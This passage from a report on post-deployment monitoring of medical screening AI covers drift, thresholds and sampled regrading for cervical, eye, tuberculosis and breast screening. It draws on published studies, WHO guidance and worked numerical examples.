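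No study has measured how much each cause contributed. But if biopsy practice explains most of the gap, the AI's real sensitivity was well below 85% from the start, and the lower figure is not evidence that its performance declined.

### AI after a positive HPV test

The PAVE strategy uses AI only to help sort HPV-positive women by their risk of severe precancer or cancer. This limits the harm if the AI gets worse, because a woman with a dangerous type of HPV is still classed as high-risk however the AI rates her photograph.

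*Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 1,832 HPV-positive women. HPV type and the AI's classification (normal, indeterminate or severe) each predicted severe precancer or cancer independently of the other.

By April 2025 the study had enrolled 50,450 women. *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (De Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium, 2026) analysed 7,535 HPV-positive women with complete data. Of these, 5.9% of those without known HIV and 12.2% of those with HIV had severe precancer or cancer. The risk was 1.8% for women with the least dangerous group of HPV types and a normal AI result. It was 42.6% for women with HIV who had HPV type 16, the most dangerous type, and a severe AI result.

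This wide range would help a clinic that can treat only some of the women who test positive. The range doesn't show how much the AI contributes, because the two extremes also differ in HPV type and HIV status. The results also don't include a sensitivity to compare with the 60.1% from the five-country study. More than a quarter of the women enrolled, at least 13,600, had HPV, and the analysis covers little more than half of them. If women with normal-looking photographs were less likely to complete their biopsies, the true risks could be different.

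### Eight eye-screening products on the same patients

Eye screening is easier to study because human graders already look at everyone's photographs. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested software on 202,886 consecutive screening encounters from north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The researchers invited 25 companies to submit programs, and eight did. The programs ran on the researchers' secure server, and the companies never saw the human grades.

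Referable retinopathy is damage serious enough for a specialist to review, and 24,479 encounters had it. The table gives each product's sensitivity for it, overall and in the youngest and oldest patients. It also gives the share of people without any retinopathy whom the product flagged, and the share of all encounters the product would send to human graders.

| Product | Sensitivity | Under 30 | 75 and over | Flagged, no retinopathy | Sent to human graders |
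|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 97.3% | 85.2% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 79.4% | 88.9% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 92.3% | 82.2% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 89.8% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

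All eight products had or were awaiting a European safety mark for medical devices, but a service using NEC would send more than three times as many people to human graders as one using MONA. MONA would miss about 3,870 of the 24,479 cases and NEC about 320. Most of the cases MONA missed were less serious. About 3,740 were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, a grade on which human graders often disagree too. MONA also missed about 63 of the 1,978 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage.

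Overall sensitivity therefore mostly reflects mild disease. It would hardly change if a product became much worse at recognising proliferative retinopathy, because this stage made up only 8% of referable cases. A programme that re-checks its AI needs to measure sensitivity separately for the most serious stage, even though cases are scarce.

For moderate and advanced retinopathy, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups of different age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, but by up to 7 points in the oldest patients. Cataracts and small pupils probably explain much of the age effect, since they make photographs harder to read. Human graders had the same difficulty. In a longer run of records from two London services, the first grader referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy, but 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

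Differences by ethnicity were larger for referable retinopathy as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of cases among White patients and 83.9% among Black patients. It also flagged 54.4% of White patients who didn't need referral, compared with 37.8% of Black patients. A product may have both higher sensitivity and more false alarms in one group simply because it gives that group higher scores. EyeArt's false alarms were more common among Black patients (48.1%) than White patients (35.8%), while its sensitivity was about 98% in both groups. If the share of Black patients in a service's catchment area rose, DRISTi's flag rate could fall and EyeArt's could rise without any change in disease rates or the software.

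The study covers one service, which uses trained photographers and drops that widen the pupil. Companies that expected poor results may have chosen not to take part. For the reference standard, a second grader re-reads only 10% of the cases that the first grader finds clear, so a case that both the AI and the first grader missed usually counted as a correct negative.

### Photographs too poor to grade

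The sensitivities in the table leave out encounters whose photographs the human graders judged ungradable. An AI should flag these people, since nobody knows whether their eyes are healthy. The published counts and percentages imply 5,622 such encounters, of which EyeArt cleared about 200 and MONA about 3,600. If these encounters count as cases that need attention, MONA's sensitivity falls from 84.2% to 75.2% overall, and from 76.2% to 59.1% among people aged 75 or over.

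*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), a smaller Indian study, found a similar problem. The team invited five companies to try their products on photographs taken with a low-cost camera and without pupil-widening drops. One company declined, and another product dropped out after interim results showed low specificity. On images from 250 people, the remaining three products had sensitivities of 60% to 80% for any retinopathy and specificities of 14% to 96%. The team chose the product with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, and its developer spent four months improving it.

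An optometrist from the local health service then used the product at a community health centre in Punjab, on 686 eyes of 343 patients. The product's sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 78.9% and its specificity was 98.1%. It detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sight. The paper also gives a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy, but this can't be right, because the AI found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so the AI caught at most two-thirds of cases. The paper seems to have swapped sensitivity and specificity, in which case the real sensitivity was about 64.7%.

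Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, and the AI rejected only four. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, and the AI accepted them all. The cataract alone was reason for these patients to see an eye doctor, but they could have gone home with a "no retinopathy" result.

Google's early field study in Thailand, which Beede and colleagues published in 2020, describes the opposite problem. The AI rejected about a fifth of the photographs that nurses took in 11 clinics, often because the rooms were poorly lit. Nurses had to retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when they could see nothing wrong in it. A strict quality check is safer for patients who make the extra journey, but some won't make it. In the Indian study, only 9 of 64 referred patients are known to have followed the advice, and many of those who hadn't gone said it was harvest time.

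The share of images an AI rejects is easy to record and makes the other figures easier to interpret. Patients and staff will probably welcome a new software version that rejects fewer photographs, but it may be clearing eyes that it can't assess. The programme should therefore have graders check some of the images that the old version would have rejected.

The quality of photographs also depends on who takes them. In Punjab, agreement between the AI and the graders about retinopathy rose from no better than chance in February 2022 to a good level in June. Duggal and colleagues attribute this to the optometrist's growing skill with the camera. Agreement could fall when an experienced photographer leaves.

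### Tuberculosis in people whose X-rays are harder to read

*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays from five community screening projects in South Africa. The study included 501 people with TB and 938 without it. The AUROC was 0.83 overall but lower in several large groups.

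| Group | AUROC in this group | AUROC in everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Living with HIV | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Had TB before | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| No symptoms | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The paper gives the p-value for symptoms as 0.0079 in one place and 0.079 in another, but the confidence intervals fit the smaller number better. The groups overlap, so the differences can't simply be added together for, say, an older person with HIV. Each group also made up a sizeable share of the people with TB, of whom 57% had no symptoms, 39% had had the disease before and 28% had HIV.

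At the supplier's threshold of 50, the software caught only 62.1% of these cases. The same version at the same threshold had caught about 90% in Dhaka, where everyone tested had symptoms. To catch 90% in the South African projects, the threshold had to be lowered to 5, and the software then also flagged 55% of people without TB.

The cases that a higher threshold misses may be less infectious on average. Scott and colleagues classed 44 people as probably infectious because their sputum or cough contained many bacteria or their lungs had cavities. A threshold of 17 caught 93% of them, compared with 80% of all cases. The difference is partly due to the definition, since cavities are easy to see on an X-ray.

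The team selected people with and without TB instead of analysing everyone in order of arrival, so this was not a full field study. Two of the five projects also took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the true sensitivity at each threshold is probably lower than reported.

### The same software and a different mix of people

When accuracy differs between groups, a programme's average can fall simply because different people attend, as the London figures for MONA show. Suppose a service has 10,000 people with referable retinopathy, half of them aged 45 to 59. A few years later it has the same number, but younger people attend less often and the service has started to visit care homes. The AI's sensitivity within each age group has not changed.

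| Age | Sensitivity | Cases before | Caught before | Cases after | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 59 | 86.7% | 5,000 | 4,335 | 2,000 | 1,734 |
| 60 to 74 | 82.9% | 4,000 | 3,316 | 4,000 | 3,316 |
| 75 and over | 76.2% | 1,000 | 762 | 4,000 | 3,048 |
| All | | 10,000 | 8,413 (84.1%) | 10,000 | 8,098 (81.0%) |

Sensitivity falls by about 3 percentage points and the AI misses 315 more people, although the software hasn't changed. The flag rate doesn't reveal the decline. Among people who don't need referral, MONA flags 12.3% of those aged 45 to 59 and 16.9% of those aged 75 or over. If the ages of people without referable disease change in the same way, the false alarm rate rises from 13.3% to 14.7%. The AI then flags more people than before, so a manager might think it had become more cautious.

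A programme can separate the two effects by calculating sensitivity within each age group and then averaging the results, weighted by the original age mix. In this example, the adjusted figure is still 84.1%, so the software works as well as it did before. If the adjusted figure had fallen too, the programme would need to look for a change in the software, the equipment or the images. The adjustment needs enough confirmed cases in every age group, including people whom the AI cleared. It can't correct for differences that the programme doesn't record, such as whether someone has cataracts.

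The unadjusted 81.0% still matters because it describes the patients who attend now. Rolling back the software would not help them. For people over 75, the service could set a lower threshold, which would give its graders more work, or send every photograph to a human.

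## What monitoring of live programmes has found

An eye-screening network in southern India measured its AI's accuracy about once a quarter for more than four years while the AI was in use with real patients, whereas a field study measures accuracy once.

### Four hundred photographs a quarter

Aravind Eye Hospitals uses a Google system called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment) to screen people with diabetes in Tamil Nadu. At some of its sites, an ophthalmologist also examines every patient. At others, such as diabetes clinics, patients get only a retinal photograph and ARDA's grade, so nobody is likely to notice that day if ARDA misses disease.

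*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the partners checked ARDA. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all the sites that used it. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph and tried to resolve any disagreement. The published results cover Aravind, the largest user, with 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

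This method, called sampled regrading, avoids the problem of partial verification because patients the AI has cleared are as likely to enter the sample as those it has flagged.

The graders could assess 3,941 of the photographs, and 146 of these (3.7%) showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for these stages. It graded four of the 146 cases as moderate, one stage too low. All 146 still met the programme's rule for referral, which covers anyone with moderate or worse retinopathy, signs of macular oedema or an ungradable photograph.

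This rule gives the programme some warning. If ARDA began to grade severe disease one stage too low, its sensitivity for severe disease would fall, but the programme would still refer every patient who had it. Staff who track both sensitivity and referrals could act before anyone with severe disease went home with a normal result.

ARDA did less well on macular oedema. In total, 398 photographs showed sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema as well as severe and proliferative retinopathy. ARDA would have sent 3.7% of these patients home, or about 15 people, all of whom had macular oedema. At the same rate, it would have missed roughly 2,000 such people among the 600,000 patients it has screened.

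The specificity of 96.4% applies to the severe grades, not to referral, so it makes false alarms seem rarer than they are. ARDA graded 674 photographs as moderate or worse and rejected another 947 as ungradable, together 36% of the sample. The graders rejected only 596, so ARDA rejected at least 351 photographs that the graders could read. The share of patients referred may differ from 36%, because staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used pupil-widening drops if none was clear.

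### How long a decline could go unnoticed

The 146 severe cases came in over 55 months, or about eight a quarter. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 87% requires 32 cases, which would take a year to collect. An exact calculation gives 42 cases, or about 16 months. Detecting a fall from 97% to 92% would require 104 cases by the formula, which would take more than three years.

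Larger samples would shorten the wait, but they are expensive. To collect 42 severe cases in a single quarter, Aravind would need about 1,300 photographs instead of its usual 250, or 3,900 expert readings with three graders for each photograph. Brant and colleagues already describe the existing process as costly.

The main results also pool all the years, which could hide a recent decline. Suppose ARDA had detected 97% of severe cases until mid-2022 and only 87% in the final year. It would have missed seven or eight of the 146 cases, for a pooled sensitivity of about 95%. Most readers would find that figure reassuring, and it lies well within the published confidence interval of 92.6% to 99.2%.

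Single-site results would be even less informative, because the 45 sites averaged about three severe cases each over the whole period. A camera fault at one clinic could easily go undetected.

The programme referred all 146 severe cases in the sample, but the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019, and 2.5% of that number is about 550 people.

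The accuracy figures leave out the 596 photographs that the graders could not assess, which ARDA should also have rejected. It rejected more photographs than the graders did, but the totals don't show whether it rejected the same ones. The figures also leave out photographs on which the three graders never agreed. Those were probably the hardest to grade, so leaving them out is likely to overstate the AI's accuracy. Staff of Google and its sister company Verily co-wrote the study, although the graders were practising ophthalmologists.

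The study therefore gives good evidence that ARDA has worked well on average, but much weaker evidence that its accuracy has been stable. Brant and colleagues list an earlier Thai study of two consecutive rounds of screening, in which ARDA's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. This drop may reflect a change in the patients rather than the software, because those with obvious disease in the first round may have gone for treatment, leaving newer and fainter disease for the second. A programme that regrades a sample every quarter should therefore also record how advanced the disease is and whether each patient has been screened before.

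### Regrading clear results in England

England's eye-screening programme checks its human graders by regrading a sample of their images. According to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015), the programme's software automatically sends at least 10% of the images graded as disease-free to a second-level grader. The local grading lead must then find and investigate every case in which the first grader missed disease that needed referral.

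The programme could apply the same check to an AI with little change, and the check would work much better than it does for a person. *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015) sets a minimum of 1,000 patients' image sets a year for most graders. If 12% of those patients need referral and a grader catches 95% of them, the grader misses six a year. A 10% check would find, on average, fewer than one of the six, which is too few to judge that grader's performance. An AI reads every patient's images, so the whole 10% sample would measure its performance.

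Based on the London comparison of eight eye-screening products, one of them, MONA, would clear about 77,000 encounters a year in a service that screens 100,000, roughly the size of the one studied. It would miss about 1,900 cases of referable retinopathy. Graders who re-read a random tenth of the cleared encounters would find about 190 of those cases. If MONA's sensitivity fell from 84% to 80%, they would find about 240, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

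The check would be far less useful for the most dangerous misses. MONA would miss about 31 cases of proliferative retinopathy a year in such a service, and a 10% sample would include about three. If the AI began to miss twice as many, the graders would find about six, a rise that could easily happen by chance. To track these cases, the service would have to re-read many more cleared photographs or follow up patients whom eye hospitals later treat. Taylor and Widdowson recommend collecting data on treatment and sight loss but acknowledge that some programmes have trouble linking their records to those of eye hospitals.

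English graders also take a regular test. According to Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening*, full participation means grading 200 image sets a year, and managers receive each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The results can show that a grader has become careless or needs training. For an AI, the test would work like any other reference image set. It could catch a bad software update but not a problem with a clinic's new camera, whereas regrading live cases can catch both.

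### Why agreement is a poor substitute for checking

Having experts review only the cases on which the AI and a human grader disagree may save work, but it can be misleading, as *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) shows. The study tested Google's system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of retinal specialists settled the disagreements, and the main analysis mostly took agreement between the AI and the local grader as correct. On that basis, the AI caught 96.8% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy.

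The specialists also examined a random 5% of the photographs on which the AI and the local grader had agreed, and confirmed the shared assessment in 96.2% of cases. When the researchers applied this rate to the photographs the specialists hadn't examined, the AI's estimated sensitivity dropped to 86.2% and the local graders' dropped from 73.4% to 61.1%.

Even a small error rate among cleared photographs matters because so many people are healthy. Suppose 3,000 of 25,000 photographs are known to show disease and the AI detected 2,900 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. If specialists then find disease in 2% of the 20,000 photographs that both the AI and a human cleared, the AI missed another 400 cases, and its sensitivity is actually 85% (2,900 of 3,400).

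The Thai figures also show a weakness in the English check, which relies on one second-level grader. A grader who misses a third of disease will find at most two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, and probably fewer if the same photographs are difficult for both. The service could still detect a trend as long as its graders stayed equally good. Sending a small part of the sample to a panel, as the partners did in India, would give it a better estimate of the AI's sensitivity.

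Graders may also look less carefully at a photograph if they know the AI has marked it "clear". The service could avoid this by mixing these photographs with ones the AI has flagged and hiding the AI's grades.

### Harder to copy in tuberculosis and cervical screening

Eye photographs suit sampled regrading because an expert can tell from the same image, months later, whether the person had the disease. TB programmes would have to ask people for sputum soon after the X-ray, before they become ill, recover or move away. TB is also rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 400 people a quarter would include about four with TB. Collecting the 52 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would take more than three years.

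Having radiologists re-read the X-rays of people the AI cleared would be cheaper than testing their sputum, but it would find only disease that a radiologist can see. The senior radiologist in the KwaZulu-Natal study detected 80.8% of confirmed cases. Re-reading could therefore reveal that an AI had begun to miss obvious TB, but it would overestimate the AI's sensitivity. A programme could re-read a large random sample of X-rays and test sputum from a smaller random sample of people.

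Regrading would work even less well for photographs of the cervix. In Lusaka, nurses who inspected the cervix directly recognised only 22.8% of precancers and cancers, and experts looking at phone photographs may not do much better. A programme would instead need biopsies or HPV tests from some of the women the AI had cleared.

Cervical cytology is more like eye screening. With AI assistance, software searches a digitised slide of cervical cells for suspicious ones and shows them to a specialist. A laboratory that keeps its slides can have a second specialist re-read a random sample of those the AI marked as normal. This would catch abnormal cells the software missed, but not disease that left no abnormal cells on the slide.

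### A wrong threshold in London, found within two weeks

A programme can also check an AI before relying on it. Between November 2023 and February 2024, researchers in London silently ran version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI at two screening services covering 12 sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the results for 9,266 women.

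The team had set a separate threshold for each service using older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, it compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's rate for the same women. It wanted the AI's rate to be at most 2 percentage points higher. The AI's rate was far above that limit, so the team raised both thresholds.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened before the change | 1,358 | 2,320 |
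| AI's recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Women screened after the change | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| AI's recall rate | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service, but at the second the AI still recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader did.

If the AI had been live as one of two readers, at least 7% of all women at each service would have needed a further opinion because the AI flagged them for recall and the human reader did not. Those extra cases might have overwhelmed the radiologists who settle disagreements. Running the AI silently, with its results kept out of recall decisions, exposed the problem without harming patients.

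### Good ranking, bad threshold

The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue, with an AUROC for single breasts of 0.98 both on the older mammograms and in the live run. The invented example below shows how this can happen. All scores rise by 4 points, for both healthy women and women with cancer, while the threshold stays at 46. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

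| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy women | 30 | 34 |
| Average score, women with cancer | 60 | 64 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Healthy women flagged | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged | 92% | 96% |

The scores keep the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But many healthy women had scores just below the threshold of 46, and a small rise puts them over it. The recall rate roughly doubles, and the AI catches a few more cancers. Raising the threshold to 50 would restore the original figures exactly. In London, the scores may have shifted less evenly, which would make the correction less exact.

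If every score dropped by 4 points instead, the AI would flag only 2.3% of healthy women and 84% of those with cancer, but its AUROC would stay the same.

The AUROC from the live run also has limits as evidence. It is based on 73 cancers, all of which the screening service found within three months. Because the AI ran silently, women whom only the AI flagged had no further tests, so any cancers among them counted as false alarms. Cancers that both the AI and the human readers missed were not counted.

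Researchers could follow the women with older mammograms for 39 months, long enough to show how much the length of follow-up affects measured sensitivity. The AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at the screening itself. When the researchers added cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Many of the later cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of the first mammogram, but the difference between the AI's two results shows why a programme must use the same length of follow-up each time it measures sensitivity.

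### Why the scores had shifted

In the older data, the AI would have recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women screened on one model of Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% of the 4,692 screened on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The newer model produced so few of the images that it barely affected the overall recall rate of 6.5%. If most of the London machines were the newer model by 2023, the change of equipment alone could explain most of the excess recalls.

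Different women were screened on the two machine models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the difference. But the result is consistent with evidence from Scotland, where de Vries and colleagues found that a software upgrade to the Selenia Dimensions tripled another AI's recall rate.

The researchers also suggest other causes. Human readers had become more selective since 2016, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between their recall rate and the AI's. Comparing the AI with human readers has this drawback because their behaviour drifts too, but the comparison is still valuable when both read the same images. If more women with suspicious mammograms had attended, the human recall rate should also have risen, so a rise in the AI's rate alone points to the AI or its images.

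### What two months could not show

In two weeks, the two services together screened enough women to show that the thresholds were wrong, but too few to show how many cancers the AI would miss at the new thresholds. Probably fewer than 30 of the 73 cancers came from the first period, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

The team therefore had to choose the new thresholds mainly by recall rate. This limits the workload but doesn't ensure that the AI catches enough cancers. The CAD4TB figures from KwaZulu-Natal illustrate the same problem for TB.

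Recall rates and cancer detection also varied widely from week to week. The researchers attributed this to changes in who attended, but chance would produce much of it. The first service screened about 350 women a week, so even if its true recall rate stayed at 11%, the weekly rate would often vary between 8% and 14%. The service found 23 cancers over the whole period, or two or three a week, so a week with none would not have been unusual.

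Checking whether the AI works equally well for different groups of women would take much longer. The researchers estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. At the detection rate in the live run, finding that many would require screening 19,000 to 25,000 women per group, at least twice the total number who took part. Their estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 examinations seems too low for that rate.

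The London services screened 10,878 women during the run. The results exclude 1,612 of them (15%) for reasons such as breast implants, technical faults and missing or extra images. In live use, these women would still need two human readers. If the share of excluded women rose after an equipment change, the AI would save less work than planned, even if its accuracy on the remaining images stayed the same.

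### EDITH and the value of a control group

England's EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, will produce far more data. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, it will involve 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre uses one AI product, which the researchers assign at random. They also randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods:

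- Two human experts read the mammograms without AI.
- One human expert reads them, and the AI acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads them first. One expert then reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, knowing the AI's result.

This design could reveal a decline that a programme using AI for everyone would miss, because without a control group, flag rates and confirmed cases cannot show whether the AI has got worse or cancer has become rarer. Women who attend the same centre on different days are screened on the same machines and come from the same area. If fewer of them have cancer one year, detection should fall under all three methods. If detection falls only on the days with AI, the likely cause is the AI or the way staff use it.

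Even this trial is too small to monitor single centres well. An average centre would contribute about 7,300 women to each group, and at 8 cancers per 1,000 women, each group there would have about 59 cancers. If one method found 20 fewer cancers than another, the difference could still be due to chance. Across the whole trial, each group would have about 1,760 cancers, and a 10% difference would stand out. But a fault in one product would affect only the centres that use it, and human readers would catch some of the cancers that the AI missed.

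According to the registry entry, one of the trial's objectives is to develop a "comprehensive post-market surveillance methodology" for national use, but the entry doesn't describe one. The planned measurements include how often the AI fails to read a mammogram, how readers behave, and interval cancers. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing products on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. The entry gives no rule on whether suppliers may update their software during the trial.

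Each centre starts with a short set-up phase. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that two experts read the mammograms as usual during this phase, and the AI may read them too, so that staff can check that everything works and get used to the AI's results. The experts may take those results into account, so this is not silent running, and their recall rate is not an independent benchmark for the AI's. If the AI's threshold were too low, as in London, readers might follow some of its suggestions and recall more women, which would make the gap between their recall rate and the AI's look smaller than it is. A centre could avoid this by hiding the AI's results for the first two weeks and showing them only after it has compared the recall rates.

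The trial's main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, so the last women to join will not complete three years of follow-up until late 2031.

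## WHO guidance and the tools given to tuberculosis programmes

The London mammography team had thousands of older images with known outcomes, and a human reader's opinion on every woman. Few TB programmes have either. TB programmes can get advice on running CAD from WHO and from the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted organisation that also offers CAD products through its purchasing catalogue.

### What WHO recommended in 2021

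In March 2021, WHO issued a conditional recommendation that programmes may use CAD instead of a human reader to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. The recommendation covers screening and triage (deciding which patients at a clinic need a TB test). WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how an expert panel reached this decision. The panel looked at version 6 of CAD4TB, version 2 of qXR and Lunit's product, without knowing which was which. It had three independent evaluations for each of the two uses. The evaluators set each product's threshold to catch 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. The evaluations' methods varied too much to combine the results, but the ranges for software and human readers overlapped so much that the panel saw little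 difference between them.

This evidence shows that each product had a threshold at which it did about as well as a person. A programme can't use the evidence to find that threshold for its own district, because finding it required sputum results, which the evaluators already had. For version 7 of CAD4TB, the threshold was about 50 in Dhaka but only 5 in the South African community projects.

The panel also pointed out that where radiologists are scarce, general practitioners often read the X-rays and may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. An AI that has lost some accuracy may therefore still be better than these general practitioners.

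### A brand, a product or a version?

The 2021 recommendation extends to any software "brand" that does at least as well as the original three in external validation. That wording leaves it unclear whether a new version of an accepted brand needs a new validation.

In 2024, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products for an independent evaluation, according to the notice that EATG republished. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) tested the products, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025. Six products met WHO's standards, including Genki, according to *Bridging the analog divide*, a study of software that can also read photographs of printed X-ray films.

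The notice gives no version numbers and no rule for updates. FIND can only have tested the versions it received, so its results are not evidence about later versions. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that WHO's full policy statement stresses the need to evaluate specific products as brands and versions change. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author at WHO, calls for programmes to control which version they run and to recheck accuracy after any substantial update. A programme should therefore treat WHO's approval as a reason to consider a product, and test each new version before using it.

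WHO has not replaced the recommendation, which remains conditional in its guideline on TB and other illnesses (WHO, 2025). In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still treated the 2021 recommendation and the 2025 policy statement as WHO's current position.

### What manufacturers must do after a sale

Prequalification is a separate WHO process in which manufacturers submit evidence that a product is safe and works as intended. WHO (2024) set out the requirements for TB software in a February draft. Pai Global TB Group's *TB screening* (2025) reports that WHO had published a technical document on the subject by May 2025, so the final requirements may differ from the draft.

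The draft is much stricter about versions than the 2021 recommendation. A manufacturer has to state the algorithm's version and release date, and list earlier versions with what changed and why. If a study used an earlier version, the manufacturer must explain why the changes don't invalidate the study's results. Given the experience with CAD4TB in KwaZulu-Natal, a good explanation would need to include results at the threshold programmes use, not just the AUROC.

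WHO uses surveillance audits to check that prequalified products still meet the requirements, and it removes those that don't from its list. Manufacturers must also report incidents and recalls when they apply, and must have procedures for measuring and improving quality.

Incident reports work well for software that crashes or mixes up two patients. They are much less likely to reveal a fall in sensitivity, because somebody has to notice a missed case before anyone can report it. The draft also leaves health ministries and programme managers to study whether the software benefits patients.

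WHO's general guidance on AI for health covers all diseases, and Nguyen and colleagues summarise its principles as safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. In their view, a TB programme that follows these principles needs human oversight of important decisions, records of the AI's outputs and of what staff did next, and documentation of software versions and performance. The principles don't specify how many of the people cleared by the AI a programme should test, or how large a fall in accuracy should make it stop using the software. But the records would make most later checks possible. For example, a programme that stores each person's score, the software version and the threshold can work out afterwards when the scores shifted.

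### The calibration toolkit, step by step

In April 2021, WHO published a toolkit for programmes that have already decided to use CAD and need a threshold. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* contains a model study protocol and instructions for an online calculator. In outline, a programme does the following:

1. It chooses whom to study. It can enrol everyone who comes for screening, recruit separate groups of people with and without TB, or use stored X-rays with known sputum results.
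2. It collects an X-ray, a CAD score and a sputum result for each person. If it enrols people as they come, the X-ray must not decide who gives sputum.
3. It uploads the data to the calculator, which works out sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold and plots them as a curve.
4. It compares the thresholds by the number of missed cases, the number of unnecessary tests and the cost, and picks the one that suits its goals and budget.
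5. It repeats the study when the product, the software version or the population changes.

The Manila project described by Carnimeo and colleagues used its routine results to make a comparison like the one in the fourth step. The table covers people who scored 28 or more on version 7 of CAD4TB.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Confirmed cases | Extra tests per extra case, compared with the row above |
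|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds 62 more people with TB and requires about 10 extra tests for each of them. Lowering it from 32 to 28 finds only seven more, at 57 extra tests each. A programme with plenty of tests might still consider that worthwhile, but one with a laboratory backlog would not. The true number of missed cases is higher at every threshold, because the project rarely tested people who scored below 28.

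The first two steps cost the most. The toolkit gives sample sizes for measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. By the standard formula, that takes about 139 people with TB if the true sensitivity is 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, a programme would have to test about 13,900 people to find that many. Recruiting known TB patients from clinics is far cheaper, but their disease is often more advanced than what screening finds, so the study may lead the programme to choose a threshold that is too high.

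### Lesotho's threshold, with two-thirds of people untested

Many countries already have a large set of X-rays from a national prevalence survey, in which researchers screen a sample of the population to estimate how common TB is. These surveys usually don't take sputum from everyone. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) tried to find a threshold from such data.

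Researchers ran version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays from 17,070 people in Lesotho's 2019 survey. Survey staff had asked for sputum only from the 5,893 people whose symptoms or X-ray suggested TB. Of these, 5,214 had usable results, and 142 of them had TB. The TB status of the other 11,856 people X-rayed was unknown, and the researchers compared six ways of handling the missing results.

| Not eligible for a sputum test | Eligible, but no usable result | Estimated prevalence |
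|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 2.7% |
| Counted as healthy | Counted as healthy | 0.83% |
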